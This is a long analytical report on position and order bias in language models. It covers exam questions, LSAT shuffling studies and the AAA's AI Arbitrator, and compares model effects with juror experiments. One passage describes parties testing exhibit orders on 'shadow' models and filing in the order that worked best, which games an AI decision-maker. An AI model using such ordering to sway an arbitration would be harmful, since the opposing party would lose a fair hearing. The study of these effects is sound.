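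The second table also suggests that position bias affected Sonnet's choice even when the wording gave it some idea of the answer. Being right added 6 points to an answer at A and nearly 27 to one at D. If Sonnet had been sure of some answers and guessed the rest by position, the gain would have been the same at both. The difference is roughly what would happen if position shifted the odds of choosing each answer, as in the earlier example of a party that gains from arguing second. It also fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture that order matters when a model is unsure between two or three plausible options and its position bias decides between them.

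GPT-5.6 was right about half the time wherever the key was. Suppose it recognised the key in a share k of the questions and guessed the rest by position alone. It would be right on the recognised questions in all four versions, which adds 4k to the sum, and its guesses would add 1 − k:

sum = 4k + (1 − k) = 1 + 3k

A sum of 2.009 then gives a k of about 34%, so GPT-5.6 would have recognised the key in about a third of the questions, a set selected using Haiku's failures. GPT-5.6's small gap doesn't prove that order never affected its answers, because a preference for A on some questions could cancel out a preference for D on others, just as flips in opposite directions can in a swap test.

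Similarly, a model with a sum of 1 does no better than chance at finding the key, but it may still be reading the options. A model that always chose the longest option would choose entirely by the options' wording and ignore position. Its sum would be about 1.11, not far from Nova Pro's, because the longest option is the key for only 27.8% of the questions in the full bank.

### Recognising the key without the question

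The questions and correct answers have been public since 2024, so a high score could come from memory rather than legal knowledge. Ovcharov checked this with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 by hiding one wrong option and asking for its exact wording, which nobody could work out from the law. Gemini reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. But they were no better at choosing the correct answer on those questions than on others, so memory is unlikely to explain most of their success. Ovcharov didn't run this check on GPT-5.6 or Sonnet.

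GPT-5.6's success on the Ukrainian options depended on their wording, since each option makes a legal claim that a model can judge without seeing the question. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) includes questions built from Swiss law exams whose options make no such claim. They read, for example, "i and iii", referring to numbered statements in the question. When Ovcharov hid the questions in 1,655 of these items, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet each scored 22.8%, slightly below chance.

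### Position or letter

Sonnet's bias against option A could come from the letter or from the option's place at the top of the list. Zheng and colleagues thought that letters were the main cause of such bias in the models of 2023. When they removed the letters and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write out its chosen option, its accuracy depended much less on where the correct answer was. The standard deviation across positions fell from 5.5 points to 1.0. They criticised Pezeshkpour and Hruschka for attributing the bias to position without testing the letters.

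Ovcharov kept the options in the same order and changed only their labels, first to Cyrillic letters and then to digits. This is how often Sonnet chose the first and last options on the 400 questions:

| Labels | First option | Last option |
|---|---|---|
| Latin letters, A to D | 9.2% | 41.5% |
| Cyrillic letters, А to Г | 9.8% | 47.7% |
| Digits, 1 to 4 | 9.0% | 31.0% |

Sonnet avoided the first option almost equally under all three sets of labels, so the letter A is unlikely to be the cause. Nova Pro's rate of choosing the first option also varied little, from 14.7% to 18.2%. But the labels had some effect, since Sonnet chose the last option much less often when it was labeled 4. Ovcharov concludes that the bias depends mainly on position and less on the label.

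That seems reasonable for Sonnet, but a model could also be avoiding the first label of any familiar series rather than the first position. The test can't rule this out, because all three sets of labels are in their usual order and the first option always has a label that means "first". The Cyrillic test is even weaker, because the Cyrillic А looks just like the Latin one.

A better test would separate the labels from their usual order. Zheng and colleagues tried this by shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option and A the third. GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for certain letters barely weakened, which they took as evidence that position contributed little. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ran a similar test on 11 models and found the results too varied to support that conclusion. When they used rare symbols with no natural order,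 the models still favoured some answers over others, and these preferences changed unpredictably when the symbols were shuffled. The relative influence of letters and positions probably differs between models, so the GPT-3.5 Turbo result may not apply to Sonnet.

### From hidden questions to exam scores

These measurements don't show how inaccurate a normal exam score is, because a model taking the exam can read the questions. With the questions visible, GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% and Sonnet 74.0% on the same 400 items. Sonnet may readily choose D when it has little other information, but not when the question clearly points to B.

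Suppose a model knows the answer to 70% of the questions and guesses the rest by position. If it always guesses A, it will score 70% + 0.30 × 29.0% = 78.7%. If it always guesses D, it will score 76.7%. The scores differ by only 2 points even though the biases are opposite and extreme. The difference could be larger if the bias also affects questions on which the model has some idea of the answer, as it seems to with Sonnet. It could also be much larger in an exam where the correct answers are spread less evenly across positions.

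Hiding the question may exaggerate position bias most in models that reason before they answer. Li and colleagues found that such models have almost no position bias when they can see the question, but DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, chose D almost three times as often as A when the question was hidden. Similarly, asking Sonnet to think step by step raised its score from 73.8% to 80.5% when the questions were visible, but when they were hidden the change was small enough to be due to chance.

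The same caution applies when a model reads the whole file in a deposit dispute and chooses between "A: landlord" and "B: tenant". Sonnet's preference for D when the question was hidden can't show how often it would change that verdict if the letters were swapped. Measuring this requires reordering the options while the model can see everything else, as *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) does with questions from the American law school admission test.

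## Shuffled answers on the law school admission test

Applicants to American law schools take the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which tests reasoning and reading and requires no knowledge of law. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Bonmu Ku shuffled the answer options and checked whether language models' scores changed. These models could read the whole question, unlike the models that saw only the options from the Ukrainian exam.

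One question from the April 2025 test concerns a claim that Massachusetts, in 1690, was the first government outside China to issue paper currency. A researcher objects that New France paid its soldiers in playing cards in 1685. Candidates have to find the assumption that makes the researcher's conclusion follow, which is that the playing cards were made of paper. None of the other four options makes it follow, so the question has one defensible answer regardless of the order in which the options are listed.

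### Two sets of questions

Ku tested eight models that reason in writing before they answer. Six are large models that Ku calls "frontier", though their makers have since released stronger ones. The other two are small models, roughly a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1, that were trained to imitate its reasoning.

The first set was the official April 2025 test, which has 77 questions and came out after every model's training data ended. The second set had 1,037 questions from ten older tests. Each model answered every question once with the five options in their original order and once with them shuffled at random. All eight models got the same shuffled version.

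These are the results for the larger set. The last column gives the share of questions that a model got right in one order and wrong in the other.

| Model | Original score | Shuffled score | Right only in original order | Right only after shuffling | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 4 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 | 1.1% |
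| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 17 | 15 | 3.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 29.7% |

The models could have seen the older tests in training. But a model that had memorised only the letters of the correct answers would have done much worse after the shuffle, and none did.

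### Did the scores change?

Ku used McNemar's test, which is the sign test used for the divided appeals, applied here to exam answers. It excludes questions that a model got right both times or wrong both times, and tests whether the remaining gains and losses are too uneven to be due to chance. No model's score changed significantly on either set.

The biggest change was on the official test, where the 8B model's score rose from 53.2% to 64.9%. Its answers went from wrong to right on 15 questions and from right to wrong on 6. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7.8% of the time. On the larger set its score moved by only 0.1 points, so the rise on the official test was probably luck.

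Kimi K2 Thinking earned the perfect score in the study's title by getting all 77 questions right in the original order, and it missed one after the shuffle. One change is too few to be significant under McNemar's test, which requires at least six because even five changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.0625. None of the large models had more than four changes on the official test, so those changes could not have been significant however they were split.

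### Can we call the scores the same?

Ku used equivalence testing because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. Equivalence testing requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter, and Ku set the limit at 2 percentage points. The data must rule out a change of 2 points or more in either direction, so the 90% confidence interval for the change has to lie entirely between −2 and +2.

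The width of the interval depends on how many questions changed. When gains and losses are nearly equal, the standard error is close to the square root of the number of changed questions, divided by the total. For QwQ-32B:

√64 / 1,037 = 8 / 1,037 ≈ 0.77 points

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, from about −1.3 to +1.3 points, so QwQ-32B passes. The 7B model changed on 308 questions, which gives a standard error of 1.7 points and an interval from about −2.0 to +3.6. Both it and the 8B model fail. Neither failure shows that order affected the score, because even over a thousand questions are too few to estimate precisely the score of a model that changes so often.

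All six large models pass on the full set of 1,037 questions. Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't pass on either the reasoning or the reading questions alone, because its reasoning score fell by 1.3 points and its reading score rose by 1.5. These shifts nearly cancel out in the total, and both could be due to chance.

Ku's summary table and detailed table differ on Claude Opus 4's reading score and one of QwQ-32B's section scores, possibly because they use different methods to compare the two runs. Recalculated from the published counts, Opus 4's reading score and QwQ-32B's reasoning score both pass if each question is compared with itself, and both fail if the runs are treated as separate groups of questions. The first method is correct here because the models answered the same questions twice.

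### How a steady score hides changed answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two orders, with these results:

| | Right after shuffling | Wrong after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Right in original order | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong in original order | 15 | 25 |

The model scores 60% both times, although 15 of its answers went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Because those two counts are equal, McNemar's test shows no difference in accuracy. The model may also have switched from one wrong option to another on some of the 25 questions it got wrong both times. If it did so on 10 of them, shuffling changed 40 of its 100 answers without changing its score.

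The same thing can happen when a question's content changes. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), adding irrelevant statements to logic problems turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right.

Ku's percentages of changed questions don't count switches from one wrong option to another, so the share of answers that changed could be higher. The 7B model changed its answer on at least 308 questions. It also got 291 questions wrong in both orders, and if it switched options on all of them, the total would be 599, or 58% of the set. GPT-5 got only 10 questions wrong in both orders, so it changed at most 15 answers, or 1.4%.

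### Position bias or noise?

Ku concludes that the small models were answering partly at random, because their gains and losses were about equal. But a position bias would also produce equal gains and losses in this test. If the correct answers are spread evenly over five positions before and after the shuffle, a model that always chooses A scores 20% both times. It loses the questions whose correct answer moved away from A (16% of the total) and gains an equal number whose correct answer moved to A. Its result changes on 32% of questions, close to the small models' rates, even though it never answers at random.

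Ku also counted how often each model chose each letter and found no significant departure from an even spread, which is a better reason to doubt a strong position bias. On 1,037 questions, choosing one letter about 24% of the time instead of 20% would have been a significant departure. Opposite preferences on different questions could still cancel out in these counts.

Another explanation is random variation between runs, which could account for all of the 7B model's changed answers after the shuffle. In a separate experiment, each model answered every question five times with the options in the same order. The 7B model gave five identical answers on only 35.3% of the 1,037 questions. On the other 64.7%, at least four of the ten possible pairs of answers disagreed, since even one different answer disagrees with the other four. Two runs of the 7B model therefore disagreed on at least 0.4 ×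 64.7% = 26% of questions on average, and probably on many more.

GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 92.8% of questions, so by the same calculation its repeated runs disagreed at least 2.9% of the time, more than the 1.4% of answers that could have changed after shuffling. The repeated runs may have been slightly noisier than the order test, since GPT-5's first answers in them scored 97.3%, but there is no sign that order affected its answers.

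### Putting the key in a fixed position

A shuffle spreads the keys over all the positions, which lets a position bias cancel out of the score. Moving the key through each position in turn, as in the Ukrainian test, prevents this. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, did so with 2,340 questions from standardised exams, 1,009 of them from the LSAT. They also asked the questions five times in an unchanged order at temperature 0.7. The models are openly available ones from 2024, and the results cover all the exams together:

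| Model | Same answer after reordering | Same answer on repeating | Lowest and highest score across orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 88.5% | 91.1% | 75.3% to 77.3% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 80.8% | 91.5% | 70.2% to 73.6% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 72.3% | 95.8% | 52.6% to 60.2% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 61.2% | 53.9% | 35.9% to 65.1% |

Qwen-2 7B gave different answers in 4.2% of pairs of identical requests and in 27.7% of pairs that listed the answer choices in different orders. Order changed many of its answers, so noise doesn't always explain why a small model is unstable. For Llama-3.1 405B, the two rates differed by less than 3 percentage points.

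Mistral Nemo's score ranged over 29 points depending on the position of the correct answer. Its answers changed more often when the same request was repeated than when the answer choices were reordered, so comparing those two rates would wrongly suggest that order had no effect.

Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a general knowledge exam with newer models. They ran GPT-5.2 without its reasoning stage but asked it to think step by step, and the gap between its best and worst answer positions was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Ku's test uses the LSAT, which is in English, so even a model that passes it might be less stable when it reads a case in another language.

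The bar exam is closer to a legal dispute than the admission test is, because it tests knowledge of law. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) gave two small models 200 questions from its multiple-choice part. Llama 2 7B chose C more often than C was correct, and Llama 3 8B did the same with both C and D. Training on past questions reduced these preferences. However, they counted how often each letter was chosen without reordering the options, so they didn't measure how many answers depended on the order. Both models are also far weaker than current ones.

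### From exam questions to disputes

The LSAT results show that order has very little effect on a large model when it knows the answer, but not what happens when it doesn't, because five of the six large models got at least 97% of the older questions right. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) gave four models every order of the options in questions from five subjects. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that Tamba could detect position bias only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, too few answers were in doubt for order to change them. QwQ-32B, at 93.2%, is the only one of Ku's large models in this range, and it changed its answer on more questions than the other five.

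Models' choices depend much more on order when there is no right answer. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) describes an experiment where models chose which of two qualities a future update should improve. Swapping the two options changed the choice in 18.8% of pairs for GPT-5.6 Terra and 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of those changes may be noise, and the models had to reply with a single letter, which left no room to reason in the reply. But both models are newer than the ones whose answers barely changed on the LSAT.

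Some legal disputes resemble LSAT questions, and others resemble the divided appeals. If the landlord has a signed inventory and the tenant has no evidence, there may be only one defensible verdict, and a strong model will probably reach it in either order. The previous tenant's letter makes the case closer. GPT-5.1 changed the winner in 17.2% of swaps in the divided appeals, whereas GPT-5 switched between a right and a wrong answer on 0.5% of LSAT questions. These are slightly different models, and noise may explain most of the flips in the appeals, but the contrast shows why an LSAT result is a poor guide to how a model will handle close cases.

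Changes that cancel out also matter more in court than on the test. A candidate who loses one question and gains another ends up with the same score, but a tenant who loses £600 because of the order isn't compensated when the order helps a tenant in another case.

Ku's experiments could help connect the two situations. A model was most uncertain on the questions where its five repeated answers differed. If shuffling changed its answers to those questions more often than asking again in the same order would, order would matter even on the LSAT when the model was uncertain.

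## An arbitration system in which the claimant files first

Language models now help to decide real disputes. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court, and the decision, called an award, is usually binding. The American Arbitration Association and its international centre offer a system called the AI Arbitrator, which drafts the award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. The claimant always files first and often files last too.

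The system began with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. In May 2026 it accepted claims of up to $25,000, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page now lists commercial cases as well. In July 2026 the association limited the system to claims for money and excluded binding arbitration in California, according to its *Release Notes*. Both parties have to opt in, which is partly why the system had produced no awards by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

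### From the first upload to the award

Suppose a plasterer claims $14,000 from a builder for unpaid work on six apartments, and the builder replies that the ceilings cracked. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set the order of filing and normally allow 10 business days for each step:

1. The plasterer files an argument, with evidence and legal authorities.
2. The builder files an answer with its own evidence, and can add a counterclaim.
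3. The plasterer can reply.
4. If there is a counterclaim, the builder can reply on that.

After the plasterer uploads exhibits and legal authorities, the system writes a description of each, which the plasterer can edit. The builder files only after this. Once all the filings are in, the system picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster. It also summarises the case, each side's position and the key issues, and adds a timeline. Both parties can comment on these summaries, and the human arbitrator reads the comments.

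The system first summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit. It then analyses each issue, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts the award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. The parties see none of this work until they receive the final award, which is normally due within five business days of the deadline for their comments.

The association says on its product page that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own", but under its rules the parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator "make a preliminary decision". The rules are more useful here, because order could change a preliminary decision even if a human later revises it.

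### Where order could make a difference

Without a counterclaim, the plasterer files both first and last, so extra weight on either the first or the last filing would help the plasterer. The builder can change this by paying $2,500 to file a counterclaim for the cost of repairs. The builder's final reply may deal only with the counterclaim, but the claim and the counterclaim both depend on who caused the cracks, so the builder would get the last word on the main question of fact.

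The rules don't specify the order in which a model reads the documents, so it may differ from the order of filing. In a presentation for UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, the association describes "task-specific agents", AI programs that each handle one part of the work. According to AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), these agents operate across the whole arbitration process. One might read only the builder's photographs, while another reads summaries from both sides. Each agent's prompt would have its own order, so there may be no single order to reverse.

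Writing summaries in stages could also matter. The system describes the plasterer's exhibits before the builder has filed its submission. This is harmless if each description is based only on the document it describes. But if the prompt also includes the plasterer's account when the model describes the builder's photographs, the model might write "cracks caused by early heating" instead of the neutral "cracks in the ceiling".

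The order of the issues could also have an effect. If the model first finds that the plasterer finished the job, it might be less likely to find for the builder on whether the plaster was sound, much as early guilt ratings affected final ones in the Polish cases. The arbitrator can edit the issues before the analysis, which gives some protection.

The timing of the steps also matters. Before the association fixed a fault in July 2026, the system could determine an award using the issue analysis before that analysis was complete. The draft could therefore have left out an issue that the system had not finished analysing. This was a software fault rather than an order effect.

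The parties also control the order within their own filings. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report, Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers of the law firm Reed Smith imagine parties testing their arguments on "shadow" models that imitate the AI Arbitrator. A party could use such a model to test its exhibits in several orders and file them in the one that worked best. The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator might serve the same purpose. It gives one party a non-binding simulated decision, and the association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* recommends it for planning and preparing settlements.

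### What the safeguards can catch

The parties can readily notice missing or inaccurate material. One fault still listed in July 2026 could make a case page wrongly show that the claimant had filed no position statement. The association asks anyone who sees this to contact it so it can check that the arbitrator has everything. But if the model summarises both sides accurately and then gives one side too much weight, the parties can't object, because they never see the analysis.

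The remaining safeguard is the human arbitrator, who is responsible for correcting any errors, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. An arbitrator can spot a wrong sum or a misread contract, but an order effect is harder to see because the arbitrator gets only one draft. A draft based on a different order might seem just as sound, as a legal expert found with the conflicting answers on the divided appeals.

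The protection also depends on how closely the arbitrator checks the evidence. When the system still handled only construction disputes, Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* criticised the association for publishing no firm guidance on this. Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath of the law firm McDermott Will & Emery write in Mealey's International Arbitration Report that an arbitrator who relies on the AI's decision without independently reviewing the evidence is more likely to make a mistake, but one who reviews all the evidence may save little time or money. Arbitrators in the association's tests reviewed case materials 30% to 50% faster than usual, according to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025), but that figure doesn't show how much of the evidence they checked themselves.

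### What the association has tested

The association developed the system using more than 1,500 of its own construction awards. LawNext reports that before the launch, it ran more than 1,000 simulated cases based on completed disputes. Arbitrators, lawyers and law students played the parties and the arbitrators. The association's benchmark is "human parity" rather than perfection. It has published estimates of savings, including 20% to 25% in time, but its UNCITRAL presentation contains no accuracy scores.

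The association doesn't mention testing for order effects in its rules, product page, release notes or UNCITRAL presentation. It may have run a test without describing it there. Without a published result, nobody outside the association can tell whether the AI Arbitrator has an order effect or which party would gain from it.

Results from other models can't fill this gap, because the favoured side in the divided appeals varied from model to model. The advocates in those appeals also wrote independently, whereas the builder in this arbitration responds to the plasterer's filed case.

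Matching the original awards in completed cases wouldn't rule out an order effect, but the simulated cases would be well suited to a test that swaps the order of the filings.

### Who gets the last word in court

Without a counterclaim, the association's filing order resembles the closing arguments in a US federal criminal trial, where the prosecution speaks first and last. German courts protect the defendant's last word and have extended it to defence lawyers. If the prosecution responds to the defence lawyer's closing speech, the lawyer may speak again, and the prosecution may not answer. The defendant and the lawyer can use this opportunity to review all the evidence or even introduce more. Engel and colleagues explain that the German rule rests on an intuition that people are most influenced by what they hear last.

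Their experiments in Bonn tested this intuition with the fictional theft from a company safe. Participants acted as jurors and received an American instruction on proof beyond reasonable doubt. They saw each of the twelve pieces of information once and couldn't go back.

In the first experiment, participants received either the incriminating evidence first and the exonerating evidence later, or the two kinds roughly alternating. On average, they rated guilt as about 10 percentage points less likely when the exonerating evidence came later. They also convicted less often, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.21).

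The second experiment added a group who read the exonerating evidence first. Some participants in each group also gave a provisional verdict halfway through. These are the results for those participants, as estimated by Engel and colleagues' statistical model:

| Order of evidence | Would convict halfway | Convicted at the end | Final estimate of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 60.5% | 32.6% | 53.3% |
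| Alternating | 26.7% | 45.0% | 59.5% |
| Exonerating first | 11.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% |

After all the groups had seen the same evidence, their conviction rates still differed by 25 percentage points, but in the opposite direction from their halfway verdicts. Among all participants in the second experiment, including those who gave no provisional verdict, the difference in convictions between the two extreme orders was statistically significant (p = 0.0002).

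The participants who were most ready to convict halfway through were the least likely to do so at the end. Engel and colleagues interpret this reversal as people correcting for a one-sided start, and conclude that legal systems needn't worry about provisional assessments. That conclusion is too reassuring, because a successful correction would have left the groups equally likely to convict.

The experiment also tests the effect of having the last word only indirectly, because it changed the order of the evidence, not the closing speeches. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might be weaker in a long trial, where jurors hear conflicting evidence before the closing speeches. But they think the parties' interpretations of the evidence would quite likely create a further bias.

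The order effect may also depend on what each side's statement covers. Engel and colleagues cite a 1962 experiment by Insko in which mock jurors showed a recency effect when the first statement ignored the opposing evidence and the second dealt with it. In the plastering dispute, the builder can answer the plasterer's evidence in detail, while the plasterer must write the first submission before seeing the builder's. The plasterer's reply may cancel that advantage, which is a reason to test the AI Arbitrator with the reply included, although a model may not react as jurors do.

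Engel and colleagues recommend giving the defendant the last word to prevent false convictions. But they designed the case so that, by Bayes' rule, the defendant was more than 99.9% likely to be guilty. By that standard, the extra acquittals were probably mistakes. Their recommendation therefore depends on the view, which criminal law accepts, that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. In the plastering dispute, awarding $5,000 too much harms the builder about as much as awarding $5,000 too little harms the plasterer, so this reasoning doesn't justify giving either party the last word.

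### Relying on an AI draft

Richman and Sabbath note in Mealey's International Arbitration Report that the association's guidance on AI tools requires arbitrators to keep complete control over their decisions. They add that France and the United Arab Emirates require a human arbitrator by law. A human signs the AI Arbitrator's award, but a losing party could still argue that this person left the real decision to the software.

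Omer Er of the law firm Michelman & Robinson expects such challenges and warns in the same report that a party may try to have an award set aside on the ground that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision. A challenge could also arise under the New York Convention, the treaty that governs how courts enforce foreign awards. Er wants arbitration institutions to disclose how much the AI contributed and what data they used. By May 2026, no court had ruled on whether an award from an AI-assisted process is enforceable, according to the National Law Review.

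A party that suspected an order effect would struggle to prove it. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. They can ask for copies of case documents, but the association decides which ones are privileged or confidential. The arbitrator can't reconsider the decision after the award, because the rules allow only corrections of clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

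## What the cases share, where they differ and what may explain them

The experiments reordered different kinds of material and measured the result in different units, so this table compares directions more reliably than sizes:

| Material reordered | Study and models | Measure | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating and exonerating evidence, Polish prosecutions | Bessis and colleagues: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | Guilt rating, 1 to 10 | Recency | 1.23 and 0.23 points with one rating, 1.80 and 0.60 with two |
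| Evidence in Old Bailey trials | Cheng and colleagues: six models, including GPT-5 | Verdict | Primacy | Telling the models to follow Bayes' rule did not remove it |
| Both sides' evidence, Chinese civil cases | Liu and colleagues: six models | Share of cases the plaintiff is predicted to lose | Towards the last party | 2.84 points on average, 16.56 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Evidence in simulated Chinese trials | Chen and colleagues: Kimi-K2.5 | Agreement with the real judgment | Not reported | Score fell from 5.47 to 5.09 |
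| Opposing arguments, divided appeals | Suttle and Lillis: 20 set-ups | Flip rate and first-party share | 11 set-ups towards the first party, 9 towards the second | Flip rates of 11% to 58%, first-party shares of 35% to 58% |
| Answer options, question hidden, Ukrainian judges' exam | Ovcharov: GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nova Pro | Gap between best and worst position of the key | Differs by model | 8.5 to 52.8 points |
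| Answer options, law school admission test | Ku: six large models | Exam score | None found | 0.3 points at most |

The order of evidence mostly produced recency effects, meaning that later evidence had more influence. The Old Bailey trials are the exception. The models there read the evidence in instalments and answered along the way, but that can't be the whole reason, because the models that gave two ratings in the Polish cases did the same and showed recency. When the order of the parties' arguments changed, some models favoured the party that argued first and others the party that argued second. Order hardly changed the exam scores of strong models when they could read the questions.

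This pattern could come from how models process position in a long text, habits they learned from ordinary writing, tie-breaking in close cases, or fixed preferences of particular models.

### Position in a long text

A model may take in some parts of a prompt better than others. Models overlook facts in the middle of a long prompt that they would have found at either end, an effect called "lost in the middle". If this explains the order effects in legal disputes, they should grow with the length of the case file, and material in the middle should influence the model least.

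Li and colleagues tested for the effect by giving models 20 documents and a question that only one of them answered. They used 500 questions in each of four languages and placed the answering document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. Most models did best when that document was near the beginning or the end, but the differences were small. In English, GPT-5.2's best and worst positions were 2.1 percentage points apart, or about 10 questions in 500, and the best and worst of five results will always differ a little by chance.

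This effect could play little part in the legal prompts, which were short. The Polish case files were only a few hundred words long, and each argument in the appeals had at most 300. Both had only two blocks of material, so there was no middle. Changing the order still moved GPT-4o's guilt ratings by more than a point. Shi and colleagues also found that prompt length had very little to do with position bias in their 15 judge models.

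Models don't always disfavour the middle item in a list. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three small models to choose between job applicants and between paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four quality levels so that each choice was between options of similar merit. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle one of three colours from the second-lowest level. Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle colour 83% of the time at the lowest level.

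Position could also matter because most language models can use earlier words, but not later ones, when processing each word. The model therefore uses the first party's argument when processing the second party's, but not the other way round. Shi and colleagues cite methods that remove position bias by changing this restriction and how the model encodes word positions, which is good evidence that the way models process text contributes to the bias.

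If the way models process text makes one position stronger, the task and the model must also affect which position that is. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B leaned towards the first party in the appeals and Qwen3-32B towards the second, although both are from the same family. Li and colleagues found that models generally did best in multiple-choice tests when the right answer came first, but did well with documents when the right one was at either end.

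### Habits learned from writing

Bessis and colleagues suggest that recency may come from models' training text. In ordinary writing, a later statement often updates an earlier one or draws a conclusion from it, and people may save their most convincing point for last. A model that learned these patterns would tend to treat the last document as decisive. Bessis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

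If they are right, most models should show recency when the material reads like a developing story, because models learn from similar text. The effect should be weaker for exam options, which don't develop like a story. Both models' results in the Polish cases fit this prediction. The human results also fit. People, who know the same conventions of writing, showed the largest order effect in the case of Mateusz S., where a laboratory report contradicts a quick police test.

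The Old Bailey results don't fit this explanation, because evidence in a trial also develops, yet all six models showed primacy. The appeals are a problem too. The last speaker in a debate has usually heard the other side, so a model with this habit should favour the second argument, but just over half the set-ups leaned at least slightly towards the first.

A direct test would keep the documents in the same order and change only how the prompt describes that order. For instance, the prompt could state that both documents reached the court together and appear in random order. If the model had been reading the second document as an update, the recency effect should then weaken.

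Yin and colleagues found another pattern that conventions of writing don't easily explain. All three models tended to choose the first of two options when both were of high quality and the second when both were poor, although the prompt had the same form. The quality level at which the preference switched varied. For job applicants, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first only at the highest of the four levels, while Llama 3 8B did so at the highest two.

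Yin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model compares options with an implicit standard from its training. An option above the standard would look better than it is, which would favour the first option listed, and an option below it would look worse, which would favour the second. Rozado (2026) reports a partly matching result, in which most models tended to prefer whoever the prompt listed first when selecting candidates for a favourable outcome. If the explanation holds in legal disputes, two strong arguments would help the first party and two weak ones would help the second. The swap test on the appeals can't show whether this happens, because it always paired a strong advocate with a weak one.

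Examples in a prompt can also bias a model toward a position. Li and colleagues put five examples with answers before each multiple-choice question. The score of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, then fell by 56.9 points when the right answer moved from A to B. Without the examples, its largest gap between any two positions was 15.3 points. The right answers in the examples may have been unevenly spread over the letters. The examples had little effect on GPT-5.2 but widened the gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is much larger than Qwen3-1.7B. Sample decisions in a judge prompt might create a bias in the same way if the party named first won most of them.

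### Tie-breaking in close cases

Perhaps order decides a case only when the model has no preference between the sides. This would explain why strong models' scores on the admission test hardly changed, since the models can work out the answers to most of those questions. It would also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 relied so heavily on position in the Ukrainian exam, where it couldn't see the questions.

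Shi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on closeness, finding that their judge models were more consistent when one of two answers was clearly better. But part of this result is true by definition, because they inferred the quality gap from the judge's own verdicts and counted each flip as half a win for each side.

Suppose a judge model compares two sets of answers to 100 questions. One set wins 50 comparisons in both orders, the other wins 10 in both, and 40 flip. The stronger set's win rate is 50 + 40/2 = 70%, which puts the quality gap at 20 points above an even split. The flips cancel out of this calculation:

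quality gap = (50 − 10)/2 = 20 points

A gap of 40 points therefore requires the two sets' consistent wins to differ by 80, so at least 80% of the verdicts must be consistent. A large gap means high consistency, whatever causes the flips.

The link with closeness is probably still real. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, who measured the gap between answers by scoring each one and also found fewer conflicting verdicts when the gap was larger. The judge models' disagreements also support the link. At least 12 of the 15 models gave the same verdict on more than half of the general questions, and the comparisons that divided them most were also the most likely to show position bias.

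Closeness explains how often order changes a verdict, but not whether the model had a preference that the order overrode or had no preference at all. Yin and colleagues distinguish the two by asking the model to choose at two temperatures. They call a preference robust if the model chooses the same option in both orders at temperature 0. If the choice changes with the order, they call the preference fragile when one option wins more often across both orders at temperature 1, and the model indifferent when neither does.

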